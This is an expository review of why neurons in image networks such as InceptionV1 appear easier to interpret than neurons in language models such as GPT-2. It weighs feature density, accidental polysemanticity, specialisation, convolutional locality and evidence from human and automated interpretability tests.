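Part of the rise in polysemanticity with depth may come from shared themes being harder to recognise in later layers. Any real rise happens even though the layers widen from 64 neurons at the start of InceptionV1 to 480 in layer 3b, which should reduce the need for features to share neurons.

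In the researchers' experience, neurons in the first MLP layer of a language model are often extremely polysemantic. That layer may have to distinguish between meanings of the same token, such as "die" in German and "die" in English. Features like "die in German" would be very rare, so the toy model predicts that they would share neurons heavily.

GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL's neurons scored better on early layers than on late ones. This result doesn't obviously agree with the previous finding, but the two may be compatible. If a neuron fires on five unrelated words wherever they appear, GPT-4 can list the words and score well, even though the neuron has no single meaning.

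*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports an experiment on neurons that standard measures had flagged as polysemantic, using text chosen for its ambiguous words. In about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated such a neuron, the two inputs shared a word form. A neuron that fires on "bank" in both the river and the financial sense may simply detect the word. The percentage could be quite different in ordinary text. But if many early neurons detect words instead of senses, their features are denser than Elhage and colleagues assumed, and features in the first layer have less need to share neurons.

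### Is a curve at one position common?

Interference depends on how often a particular curve appears at a particular position, and by that measure curves may also be rare, even though nearly every photograph contains one somewhere. Elhage and colleagues use edges, curves and dog heads as examples of sparse features because most positions in an image contain none of them.

The best-studied curve detector, neuron 379, was active in about 11% of cases, usually weakly, so clear curves at its preferred angle must be rarer than that. Text also has dense features, such as commas and the word "the", which are probably about as common among tokens as many curves are among image positions. If density explains the gap in interpretability, it is probably because language models need to represent many more very rare things.

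Sparse autoencoders allow a rough comparison of images and text, because we can count how many of an autoencoder's features are active at each position. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP's image half divides a picture into patches and represents each one by a vector. The paper reports 300 to 700 active features per patch, compared with 20 to 50 per token in GPT-2. Those ranges imply a difference of 6 to 35 times, although the paper gives 3 to 14.

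A companion paper gives similar figures. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, report more than 500 active features per patch, and cite 12 to 74 per token for GPT-2 Small. The autoencoders explained a comparable share of the variance in both cases. These results fit the density argument, but *Prisma* offers four possible reasons for the difference and leaves the question open:

- Visual information may be denser, and may lack the long tail of rare items found in language.
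- The CLIP model divides a picture into only about 50 patches, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, so each patch may have to carry more.
- CLIP adds a summary token that stands for the whole picture, and this behaves differently from the patches.
- Researchers developed the training methods for language models, and these methods may work less well on images.

To adjust for the difference in patch size, Joseph and colleagues divide the 500 by 20, which gives 25 features per patch and removes the gap. This adjustment helps in comparing how much information pictures and text contain, but it is less relevant to interference, because features interfere when they are active in the same vector, whatever the patch size. CLIP's vectors have 768 coordinates, as GPT-2 Small's do, but seem to hold about ten times as many active features. If both dictionaries had 49,152 features, as CLIP's does, the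 storage formula would require nearly seven times as much width for 500 active features as for 50.

The counts are much less useful as estimates of density. The average density of an autoencoder's features is

average density = active features per position / size of the dictionary

For CLIP, the average density is about 1% (500 active features out of 49,152). For GPT-2, researchers have used dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features. If 50 features were active per token, the average density would be 0.16% with the smaller dictionary and 0.04% with the larger one, even for the same model and text. An average also hides the rare features, which matter most here.

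Experimenters also influence the number of active features. Many autoencoders have a penalty on activity, and a stronger penalty leaves fewer features active, while others have a fixed limit. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes autoencoders for a larger CLIP model that allow about 20 active features, as few as in GPT-2. *Prisma* cites an autoencoder for another image model with 122,631 features active for a single summary token.

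A low limit on the number of active features per patch doesn't guarantee that the features are monosemantic. Joseph and colleagues still found polysemantic features when they allowed 64 or 128 per patch, and they suggest that CLIP may need more. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, observe more generally that autoencoders that reconstruct their input accurately from few features often fail to learn monosemantic ones. A fair comparison would have to match reconstruction quality, dictionary size and how polysemantic the learned features are.

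Even then, it would compare two transformers. CLIP's summary token has about as many active features as GPT-2 in the early layers and many more in later layers, although the images are the same. The number of active features therefore depends on what the model uses a vector for as well as on the data, and the counts for CLIP may not apply to a convolutional network like InceptionV1.

### Sharing by accident

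Neurons might also become polysemantic when a network has enough of them for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that a network's random initial weights can cause this. By chance, each feature starts with a slightly stronger connection to one neuron than to the others. Training strengthens that connection, and a penalty on activations pushes the feature onto that one neuron. If two features start with their strongest connections to the same neuron, both may end up there.

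With m neurons, any two features have the same favourite with probability 1/m, and n features form about n²/2 pairs. In half of these collisions the two weights have the same sign, so the features interfere and one of them loses its place. In the other half the signs are opposite, as in h = x₁ − x₂, and both features can stay. This gives

expected polysemantic neurons ≈ n² / 4m

For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the results followed the formula fairly closely. The expected number falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons, or 64 per feature.

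The toy model is hard to apply to real networks partly because its hidden layer has no activation function. This lets a neuron represent one feature with positive values and another with negative values. InceptionV1's neurons can't do this because their activations are never negative. GPT-2's neurons barely can, but Llama's gated neurons can.

Every training input also contained exactly one feature, which is a reasonable approximation when features are rare. Two features whose weights on the same neuron had opposite signs therefore never interfered, so sharing the neuron did not increase the loss. If the features had often appeared together, their interference would have increased the loss and might have moved them to separate neurons. So the accidental account may also predict cleaner neurons when features are dense.

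*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) provides further evidence that the starting point of training matters. It reports that many neurons became monosemantic when they began training with a negative constant added to their input, even though there were fewer neurons than features. Networks that started without the constant did not develop many monosemantic neurons, and their loss was no lower. Two networks could therefore do equally well on the same data and still differ in how easy their neurons are to interpret.

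### Neurons that specialise

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (August 2026), Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues describe a pressure in the opposite direction. They trained networks with a single hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on artificial data that fell into separate clusters. Within each cluster, the correct output depended on one direction in the input, and this direction differed from cluster to cluster. The networks therefore had to learn to identify an input's cluster and apply the right function, despite training without cluster labels.

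They called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely within the plane formed by one cluster's centre and its predictive direction (a cosine of at least 0.9). They then measured how much of the neuron's activity came from that cluster:

M_j = E[h_j² | own cluster] / Σ_r E[h_j² | cluster r]

In the experiment with 50 clusters, a network with ReLU neurons had about 22% of the neurons that mattered to its output specialised. Of these, 99.5% got more than half their activity from their own cluster, while a neuron equally active on all 50 clusters would get 2% from each. With GELU, the smoother function that GPT-2 uses, about 75% were specialised, but only 65% of those got more than half their activity from their own cluster. Weights with random orientations almost never met the standard for specialisation.

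Abedsoltan and colleagues also proved, for a simplified version of the task, that neurons starting with very small random weights each turn towards a single cluster early in training. Which cluster a neuron turns towards is random, so a layer needs more neurons than clusters to be likely to cover them all. For 25 clusters, about 200 neurons give a 99% chance of doing so. They also found that, as the number of clusters grows, a network with specialised neurons can learn the task from far fewer examples than methods that use one set of directions for all the data, which suggests why specialisation is useful.

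Clusters never occur together, so by the interference argument they should be ideal candidates for sharing. But this network had 4,096 neurons for 50 clusters and didn't need to share, so the density argument makes no strong prediction about it. The result is harder to reconcile with accidental sharing, which should occur under these conditions. One difference is that Lecomte and colleagues' network only had to copy its inputs, while this one had to compute a separate function for each cluster. Both pressures may also have been at work, since most of the ReLU neurons that mattered were not specialised.

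### What each account predicts for images and text

We can't tell which of these causes produced a polysemantic neuron just by finding one. Shi and colleagues note that a rotation away from the neuron axes can also mix features that don't overlap. But the accounts lead to different predictions about which networks should have the most mixed neurons. The predictions below are extrapolations, because all three accounts rest mainly on artificial data.

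| Account | Image networks | Language models | Effect of widening a layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare features share neurons | Clean neurons for common shapes and textures, more mixing for rare objects | Clean neurons for common words and punctuation, heavy mixing for rare names and senses | Mixing falls as room for features grows |
| Features collide by accident | Some mixing at any width | The same, or more if there are more features per neuron or they occur together less often | The number of mixed neurons falls in proportion to 1/m |
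| Neurons specialise in clusters | Neurons for separate kinds of picture | Neurons for separate kinds of text, such as German or computer code | More neurons available for each cluster |

Specialisation gives no reason to expect cleaner neurons in image networks. If anything, it might favour language models, because text divides fairly naturally into languages, subjects and formats. It also does little to explain curve detectors, which are useful for nearly every kind of picture. Accidental collisions could produce a difference between the two kinds of network, because the number of collisions grows with the square of the number of features. Ten times as many features in a layer of the same width would mean a hundred times as many collisions. But this calculation assumes at least one neuron per feature, and a language model that stores facts about millions of people and places may have far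 more features than neurons.

Density is the only one of the three that directly predicts a gap in the observed direction, and it implies that the gap depends on what a network has to learn, not only on whether it processes images or text. Elhage and colleagues point out that a sufficiently general vision model might benefit from representing every species of plant and animal and every manufactured object. Such a model should have many mixed neurons, even if it is convolutional. Likewise, a language model trained on simple text with a small vocabulary should have cleaner neurons than GPT-2.

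## Can weight sharing or spatial structure explain it?

Weight sharing can't explain the gap by itself, because a transformer's MLP layers reuse their weights at every token much as a convolutional layer reuses its filters at every position. The spatial structure of images is a better candidate. Several experiments have produced small, simple filters from images without using convolution, though nearly all of these experiments concern the first layer of a network.

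### What a shared filter saves

The maps in layer 3b of InceptionV1 have 28 by 28 positions, and a curve can appear at any of them. Without weight sharing, a network would need a separate neuron at each position to detect one orientation everywhere. For ten orientations, the numbers are

with sharing: 10 filters

without sharing: 10 × 28 × 28 = 7,840 neurons

Layer 3b has 480 filters. If it had 480 unshared neurons instead, they couldn't detect even one curve orientation at each of the layer's 784 positions, so the layer would have to leave some positions uncovered or have each neuron respond to several features. With weight sharing, the curve family takes up ten filters and leaves 470 for other features.

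In Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, the rule that a convolution imposes on its weights takes this form:

W[(x₁, y₁, a) → (x₂, y₂, b)] = W[(x₁+Δx, y₁+Δy, a) → (x₂+Δx, y₂+Δy, b)]

Here a and b are features, and the pairs of coordinates are their positions. The weight depends on how far apart the two positions are but not on where they lie in the image. Olah and colleagues consider this one of their biggest advantages over neuroscientists, who have to deal with tens of thousands of copies of a feature at different places in the visual field.

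However, whether sharing frees capacity depends on the comparison. A convolutional layer with 480 filters computes 480 activations at each of 784 positions, or 376,320 in total. A layer with 376,320 unshared neurons would also have 480 at each position, so sharing doesn't give features more room than they would have in that layer. It does save weights (25 for a 5×5 filter on one incoming map, against 19,600 for 784 separate copies) and a great deal of labelling.

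In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023), Lu, Doerig and colleagues trained image networks without weight sharing, using as many units as a matching convolutional network. In the last layer, units that preferred faces, tools or scenes were scattered with no visible order. Adding a penalty for differences between the weights of neighbouring units produced smooth maps of preferred orientation in the first layer and clusters of similar units in the last. They didn't measure how interpretable the units were. But the scatter suggests that without sharing, knowing what one unit detects would reveal little about its neighbour, so researchers would have to interpret the units at each position separately.

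### An MLP layer is also a convolution

In the formula for a convolutional neuron given at the start, the sum runs over every offset d within the filter's window. If the window covers only one position, the sole remaining offset is d = 0, and the activation of neuron k at position p becomes

a_k(p) = ReLU( b_k + Σ_j w_kj · a_j(p) )

A neuron in a plain MLP layer computes, for token t,

h_k(t) = f( b_k + Σ_j w_kj · x_j(t) )

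Apart from the activation function, an MLP layer is the same as a convolution with a window of one token. (A gated layer like Llama's multiplies two such convolutions together.) GPT-2 applies each MLP neuron to up to 1,024 tokens at a time, which is more positions than a filter in 3b has. If reuse forces a filter to detect something useful everywhere, it should do the same to an MLP neuron.

Neurons with a one-position window can also be easy to interpret. The second layer of InceptionV1, conv2d1, has this kind of window, and its edge detectors are among the better understood neurons in the network. They can detect edges because the layer below has already combined neighbouring pixels.

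In a transformer, attention does this combining. Suppose e(s) is the vector of token s before an attention layer with a single head. Leaving out normalisation, the vector that reaches the MLP is

x(t) = e(t) + Σ_s A(t,s) · V e(s)

where V is a fixed matrix and A(t,s) is the weight that the attention layer gives to token s when it updates token t. The weighted sum inside an MLP neuron is therefore

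w_k · x(t) = w_k · e(t) + Σ_s A(t,s) · ( w_k · V e(s) )

A convolutional filter has a separate weight for each offset, and these weights stay fixed after training. In the MLP neuron's sum, the effect of another token depends on the attention weight A(t,s), which the model recomputes for every text, so the same neuron may respond to a word two tokens back in one sentence and thirty tokens back in another.

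This flexibility makes the weights harder to read. Olah's team could lay out the weights of a curve detector on a 5×5 grid and see a curve. An MLP neuron has no such grid, and its weights alone don't show which other tokens affect it. This difference between the architectures concerns how a neuron receives information from its neighbours, not weight sharing.

### How images differ from text

The data differ too. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (Lufkin, Saxe and Grant, 2025) lists two defining properties of natural images. One is translation invariance, meaning that shifting an image doesn't change how likely it is. The other is weak long-range dependence, meaning that the value of one pixel is little help in predicting the value of a distant one.

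Text is roughly translation invariant, since most words can occur anywhere in a passage. It is much less local than an image, because a name in the first paragraph can determine a word in the tenth. Pixel values also vary smoothly, and a patch a few pixels wide often contains a flat area or part of an edge. Tokens have no such continuity. A vocabulary of 50,000 allows 2.5 billion pairs of neighbouring tokens, and knowing what one pair means tells you little about what a slightly different pair means.

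A filter over a small patch of an image may therefore have only a few kinds of features to detect. If so, simple local filters should appear even in systems without built-in convolution.

### Learning local filters from images

In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, tested whether a general rule for compressing photographs would produce such filters. They described each image patch I as a weighted sum of learned patterns φ_i, with a coefficient a_i for each pattern, and minimised

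E = Σ_{x,y} [ I(x,y) − Σ_i a_i φ_i(x,y) ]² + λ Σ_i S(a_i / σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that favours using few patterns at a time, such as S(x) = log(1 + x²). Two coefficients of 1 give a penalty of 2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39, while a single coefficient of √2, which has the same total squared size, gives log 3 ≈ 1.10.

Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16 patches from ten nature photographs. Most of the patterns became small edges or stripes, each with its own position, orientation and scale. Nothing in the algorithm specified edges, and each pattern could have filled the whole patch.

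Two controls show that these shapes came from the photographs. When the researchers built artificial images from single pixels, the algorithm learned single pixels, and when they used stripes that filled the patch, it learned the stripes. Principal components analysis, which uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, didn't find local patterns in the photographs. Its results looked the same when the researchers scrambled the images, preserving those correlations but destroying the edges.

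This result doesn't explain why image neurons are clearer than language neurons, because the penalty on activity was partly responsible for it. Sparse autoencoders minimise a similar objective and also find readable directions in language models. We need to know whether local filters appear in ordinary neurons without such a penalty.

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, found a case where they do. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons, each connected to every pixel of a 28×28 artificial image. The images were random blotches with sharp edges, and the network had to tell coarse blotches from fine ones. To measure how concentrated a neuron's weights were, the researchers used

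IPR(w) = Σ_i w_i⁴ / ( Σ_i w_i² )²

This is 1/784, or about 0.001, if all 784 weights are equally large, and 0.04 if only 25 are nonzero and those are equally large.

About half the neurons became local, and the other half developed wave patterns that spanned the image. In larger networks, the local neurons together covered the whole image and closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. The network had therefore learned something like weight sharing, although it learned each copy of a filter separately. When Ingrosso and Goldt repeated the experiment with blurry images that had the same correlations between pairs of pixels, no neuron became local.

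Sharp edges make the distribution of pixel values strongly non-Gaussian, but not every non-Gaussian distribution leads neurons to learn local filters. Lufkin and colleagues derived equations for how a single neuron learns this task. The equations predict that no local filter will form on elliptical distributions, even those that are far from Gaussian, and simulations with many neurons gave the same result. Text is also far from Gaussian, since each token is either present or absent, so being non-Gaussian isn't enough to distinguish images from text.

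Ingrosso and Goldt acknowledge that fully connected networks don't develop this structure when they learn to classify ordinary photographs, unless the training includes something extra. One example is pruning, which repeatedly removes the smallest weights and retrains the rest. In *How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields*, Redman, Wang and colleagues (2024) removed 30% of the remaining weights in each of ten rounds, which left 2.8%. The surviving weights formed local clusters when the network was trained on small photographs from ImageNet, but not when it was trained on Gaussian data with the same average and pairwise correlations. Clusters also didn't form when the researchers removed weights at random from the network trained on photographs.

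The other addition is a penalty on weights. Neyshabur (2020), in *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch*, used a method called β-LASSO, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and sets the smallest to zero. The method uses no information about which pixels are neighbours, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way wouldn't change its accuracy. Yet the network trained with it learned first-layer filters that were sparse and local. With ordinary training, the same network learned filters that covered the whole image, although nearby weights tended to be similar.

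This also casts some doubt on Olah and colleagues' remark that a fully connected network trained on images will learn the same small edge filters repeatedly at different positions. They cite no experiment for it, and Neyshabur's experiment needed a penalty on weights to produce local filters.

### Locality matters more than sharing, at least for accuracy

Neyshabur also tested small windows and weight sharing separately. He compared a convolutional network with one whose neurons had the same small windows but didn't share weights, and with one whose neurons took input from the whole layer below. The table shows their accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after 4,000 passes through the data.

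| Network | Local and shared | Local, not shared | Fully connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer | 87.05% | 85.86% | 78.63% |
| Eight convolutional layers | 89.79% | 86.07% | 63.62% |

Removing weight sharing lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 percentage points. Also removing locality lowered it by a further 7 points in the shallow network and 22 in the deep one. Training with β-LASSO raised the shallow fully connected network's accuracy to 85.19%, close to that of the shallow locally connected network.

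Neyshabur didn't examine what the neurons meant, and a network can be accurate without being interpretable. A local filter can still be polysemantic, and a filter that spans the image can have a simple meaning, such as stripes of a certain width. But a filter limited to a small patch can combine fewer things. These experiments suggest that local filters suit photographs, and a convolutional network has them by design, without pruning or a penalty.

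These results are much weaker evidence about deeper layers. A first-layer filter reads pixels, so we can look at its weights as a picture. The results don't establish whether image statistics also encourage separate neurons for snouts and car wheels. Olshausen and Field left later stages of vision as an open problem.

### Families of rotated and mirrored neurons

Many of InceptionV1's neurons are variations on a common template. The ten curve detectors are rotated copies of one another, as the tests described earlier confirmed. Olah and colleagues found families related in other ways too:

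- **Scale.** Circle detectors come in many sizes, with the small ones in early layers and the large ones in later layers.
- **Colour.** Some neurons detect one hue in the centre of a patch and the opposite hue around it, and the family covers many hues.
- **Reflection.** In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and mirrored pairs more so, such as detectors for dog snouts pointing left and right.

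The architecture doesn't impose any of these families. A convolution shares weights only across positions, and nothing in InceptionV1 ties a curve detector to its rotated versions. The network learned these families from photographs, which contain edges at every angle. The change in the middle layers probably occurs because photographs show dogs facing left about as often as right, but seldom upside down.

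The symmetry extends to the connections between neurons. If T is the transformation, such as a rotation, then approximately

W[a → b] = W[T(a) → T(b)]

For example, one neuron detects a person beside an animal. Human detectors in the previous layer excite it on the side where the person should be, while dog detectors inhibit it there and excite it on the other side. The mirrored neuron swaps the two sides.

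Families make labelling easier because one explanation covers many neurons. Olah and colleagues compare this to finding the same function copied throughout a computer program, where you "only need to understand it once". Researchers can also check one neuron's label by testing what it predicts about the responses and weights of the others in its family.

The team tested such a prediction by training a new network in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. If the families in InceptionV1 were real, similar ones should appear in the new network. In the layer corresponding to 3b, the team found detectors for curves, object boundaries and fur parting in a particular direction. The network's accuracy was very poor, which they attributed to a lack of tuning.

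Some families are missing members, and the copies are not exact, so an explanation of the template may miss something about an individual neuron. Finding the families also took a lot of searching. More importantly for the comparison with language, belonging to a family doesn't make a neuron monosemantic. A neuron that fires for both cats and cars could have a mirrored copy that does the same.

Families probably helped Olah's team reach their estimate of 80% for the early layers. Working out what the texture-contrast neurons in 3a did explained fifteen neurons at once. But families can't account for much of the twofold difference between random samples of image and language neurons, because raters judged each neuron in those samples separately.

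### Are there families in language models?

The three "die" neurons in the SoLU model look like a small family. They respond to the same token but differ in the surrounding language, much as curve detectors respond to the same shape but differ in orientation. Elhage and colleagues report that features in early layers often deal with tokens in different languages or with words made of several tokens. This evidence is only suggestive, because they were describing types of feature and not looking for families.

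A proper search would need a transformation of text that plays the part of rotation, such as turning singular into plural or "Wednesday" into "Thursday". The researcher would apply it to text that activates neuron a and see whether another neuron, b, fires instead. To compare weights, suppose a matrix R turns the vectors x of the original text into those of the changed text. If a and b are siblings, then

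w_b · (R x) ≈ w_a · x

No work discussed here has done such a search. A positive result could change how we interpret some failures, such as Huang and colleagues' "days of the week" neuron, which didn't fire on "Thursday". If sibling neurons covered the days it missed, the label would be wrong for this neuron but a good description of the family. Sibling neurons wouldn't explain why this neuron also fired on unrelated text.

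Families in language are probably smaller and less regular than in images. Rotating any image patch by any angle gives another plausible patch, but only some words have a plural, many plurals are irregular, and German "die" has no single English equivalent. Several neurons may also carry the same signal without being transformed copies of one another, as the "an" neurons in Llama do. Such duplicates reduce the number of different things to explain, but they don't form a pattern that a researcher could use to predict the next neuron.

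### The version that survives

A narrower explanation is still plausible for early layers. Each neuron in the early layers of an image network takes input from a small, fixed patch of the image, and small patches of photographs contain a limited set of shapes that recur at many angles, sizes and colours. This may make these neurons easier to interpret. A language model's first MLP layer has no obvious equivalent of shapes such as edges. The difference would explain why people find the first layers of image networks the easiest to describe and the first MLP layer of a language model among the hardest. However, GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons scored better on early layers.

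Spatial structure should explain less in deeper layers, because neurons there combine information from larger areas of the image. This fits the increase in polysemantic neurons from layer 4d onwards. It also means spatial structure does little to explain the interpretable neurons that remain there, such as the car detector, which responds to a whole object.

Spatial structure is also hard to separate from feature density, since the shapes found in small image patches are probably more common than most names and word senses. Comparing InceptionV1 with GPT-2 can't show whether the fixed window or the image data matters more, because InceptionV1 has both and GPT-2 has neither. Vision transformers and convolutional networks trained on text each have only one of the two, so they can help separate the effects.

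## What happens when the data or the architecture is changed alone?

When researchers train a transformer instead of a convolutional network on photographs, people understand its individual neurons about as well. This suggests that convolution is not the main reason InceptionV1's neurons are easier to interpret than GPT-2's. There is much weaker evidence about the effect of the opposite change, which keeps the architecture and replaces photographs with text.

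| | Convolutional network | Transformer MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | People pick the more activating of two images about 80% of the time | Also about 80% |
| Text | Some units respond to particular words and phrases | About a third of neurons have a clear theme in quick human ratings |

If a single test gave a score S for each cell, we could split the gap into two steps:

S(photographs, convolution) − S(text, MLP) = [S(photographs, convolution) − S(photographs, MLP)] + [S(photographs, MLP) − S(text, MLP)]

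The first bracket changes only the architecture and the second only the data. The gap could divide differently if we went through the text-and-convolution cell instead, for example if convolution helps with photographs but not with text. Nobody has scored all four cells on the same test, and most comparisons change more than one thing.

### Convolutional networks and transformers on the same photographs

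In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had crowd workers test units from nine image models. The smallest was InceptionV1, with 6.8 million parameters. The others included ResNet-50; ConvNeXt-B, a much newer convolutional network with 89 million parameters; and ViT-B, a vision transformer. They also included CLIP versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B, which were trained on 400 million captioned pictures instead of about a million ImageNet photographs.

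In each trial, a worker saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. Two new photographs appeared between these sets, and the worker had to choose the one that activated the unit more. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model, and 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

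Workers chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. They did slightly worse on ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B than on InceptionV1, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. Neither larger models nor more training data improved the workers' accuracy.

If workers recognise the right image in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, then

score = k + (1 − k)/2

so a score of 80% means that they recognised it in about 60% of trials. We can use the same formula to ask how large a difference to expect if architecture caused the gap. In the random samples discussed earlier, 69% of image neurons and 35% of language model neurons had a clear theme. If workers always succeeded on clear neurons and guessed on the rest, the scores would be 84.5% and 67.5%, a difference of 17 points. Zimmermann and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of 10 points,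 so they would probably have noticed a drop that large between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

That calculation is crude, partly because a neuron with several meanings can score well on this test. If a neuron fires for cats and cars, both will probably appear among its nine reference images, and a worker shown a new photograph of a cat can match it to the cats. The experiment shows that people can recognise what strongly activates a vision transformer's units about as well as they can for a convolutional network, but not that the two have equally few polysemantic neurons.

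The test also covers only extreme activations. When the researchers chose the two new photographs from less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile, performance dropped sharply. Units that were easy in the original test did not necessarily stay easy. This harder version used only ResNet-50 and its CLIP counterpart, both convolutional, so we don't know whether performance would have dropped more for a transformer.

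Oikarinen and Weng's simulation test is useful here because it covers the whole range of activations. On that test, MLP neurons in the last block of a vision transformer scored almost as well as neurons in the last stage of ResNet-50, although this comparison covers only late layers.

The comparison between models isn't perfectly controlled either. The InceptionV1 units came from the last layers of its blocks, whereas the units from other convolutional networks also came from normalisation layers, which rescale activations. The transformer units came from MLP layers. The models also differ in size, width and accuracy. Any of these differences could hide a small advantage or disadvantage of convolution.

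Changing the architecture does affect feature visualisation, because the standard method produced incoherent pictures for vision transformers. A published alternative gave clearer ones, but Zimmermann and colleagues rejected it because one step adds large amounts of noise and in effect searches for activating images at random, so they tested the transformers only with real photographs. In the convolutional networks, real photographs helped workers more than synthetic images did, so losing feature visualisation should not matter much to a quick rating. It matters more to detailed studies like the one on curve detectors.

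### An automated version of the test

Testing every unit in InceptionV1 with crowd workers would have cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the workers with a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the reference images that activate a unit most and least, and q⁺ and q⁻ the two new photographs. If f is the similarity of two images, then

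s(q, E) = the average of f(q, e) over the images e in E

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−αD))

Here p is the estimated probability of a correct choice, and a unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials. D is large when each new photograph resembles its own set of references more than the other set. The constant α sets how quickly p rises with D, and the researchers fitted it to human scores for 5% of the units tested in 2023. Because the formula averages similarity over all the references, it should give a neuron that responds to both cats and cars a somewhat lower score than human workers' choices would.

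The automated scores closely matched the human ones, with a correlation of 0.98 across model averages and 0.80 across individual units. The researchers estimated that noise in the human scores limited the correlation for individual units to 0.82. They also used the method to choose the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in each of two networks. New workers found the first group easier than random units and the second group harder.

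The method was applied to more than 70 million units in 835 image models. Model averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with InceptionV1 the highest. The clearest units scored about 0.95 in most models, and the averages differed mainly because some models had more low-scoring units, rather than because all their units were slightly less clear. In the most variable models, the scores formed two groups, one of them close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing.

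Linear layers, the kind that make up a transformer's MLP, scored slightly higher than convolutional layers, and both usually scored higher than normalisation layers. These differences were small but statistically significant. They are hard to reconcile with the idea that convolution itself makes units clearer. Other convolutional networks scored lower than InceptionV1, so its high score must have another cause.

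This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, because most models don't contain every type of layer. Some of the units also aren't neurons in the sense used here, because a linear layer's output hasn't yet passed through an activation function. Some linear layers in a transformer write directly to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. If anything, including these outputs should lower the scores of linear layers.

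Wider layers tended to have higher interpretability scores. When Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel divided convolutional and linear layers into five groups by relative width, the correlation between width and score was 0.94. This fits the idea that features share neurons less when a layer has more neurons, although width often changes with depth. Width can't directly explain why language model neurons are harder to interpret, because language models have wider layers. A base-sized vision transformer has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, compared with 6,400 in GPT-2 XL and 14,336 in Llama-3.1-8B. The idea could explain the difference only if language models represent so many more features that they still have fewer neurons per feature.

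Interpretability scores also varied with depth. They started high, fell over the first fifth of a network, and then rose until shortly before the end. People who inspected InceptionV1, however, had found its early layers the easiest to interpret and its later layers increasingly polysemantic. The results may differ because the automated test, like Oikarinen and Weng's, averages a channel's activation over the whole picture, which underrates detectors of small local shapes. The test is therefore least reliable for early visual neurons, where a small fixed window is most likely to help. Its results are evidence against the idea that convolution makes neurons easier to interpret throughout a network, but it may still do so in the first few layers.

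An exploratory comparison by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found no systematic difference in interpretability score between a vision model's original units and the features of two kinds of sparse autoencoder. In language models, by contrast, autoencoder features are much easier to interpret than neurons. Either the vision units were already fairly clear, or this test can't detect the kind of improvement that autoencoders make.

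### Training can change clarity by itself

Units can become harder to interpret even when the architecture and the data stay the same. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and scored how interpretable its units were after each of 100 passes through the photographs. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for things like colours and shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

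More accurate image models also tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. InceptionV1 is an old classifier with modest accuracy by current standards, so comparing it with a capable language model may exaggerate the effect of the data. Using a more accurate image model would be fairer, but given the range of 0.80 to 0.91, it would probably remove only part of the gap.

The training task may matter too. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compares six vision transformers using 13,400 responses from 377 people, who either predicted where a feature would fire in a new image or described what it represents. Features from DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP were consistently less interpretable than those from supervised models of the same size, which learned from labelled images. A model's performance on other tasks didn't predict its interpretability, so greater capability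 alone doesn't seem to explain the difference.

This result is about features found by sparse autoencoders, so it doesn't directly apply to neurons. It does suggest that InceptionV1's training task gives it an advantage over GPT-2, separate from any advantage of working with images. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into a fixed set of named categories, so it can ignore much of what distinguishes two photographs in the same category. GPT-2 learned to predict the next token in text about nearly anything, and has to represent any detail that helps its prediction.

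The 2023 human test found no clear evidence that CLIP training made individual units harder to interpret, but CLIP training did change which layers were easiest to interpret. In the CLIP versions of both ResNet-50 and ViT-B, units in later layers were easier to interpret than units in earlier ones. This relationship was much weaker in the versions trained on ImageNet. Since the same change appeared in both architectures, the training data or the training task was probably responsible. CLIP training changed both the data and the task, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

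Zimmermann and colleagues also checked whether units that fire rarely are easier to understand, and found no meaningful relationship. This doesn't directly test the density argument, because the density of a feature is different from how often a neuron fires. A neuron shared by ten rare features can fire as often as one that represents a single common feature. To test the argument, researchers would need to know which features each neuron represents.

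### Splitting mixed units in vision and language models

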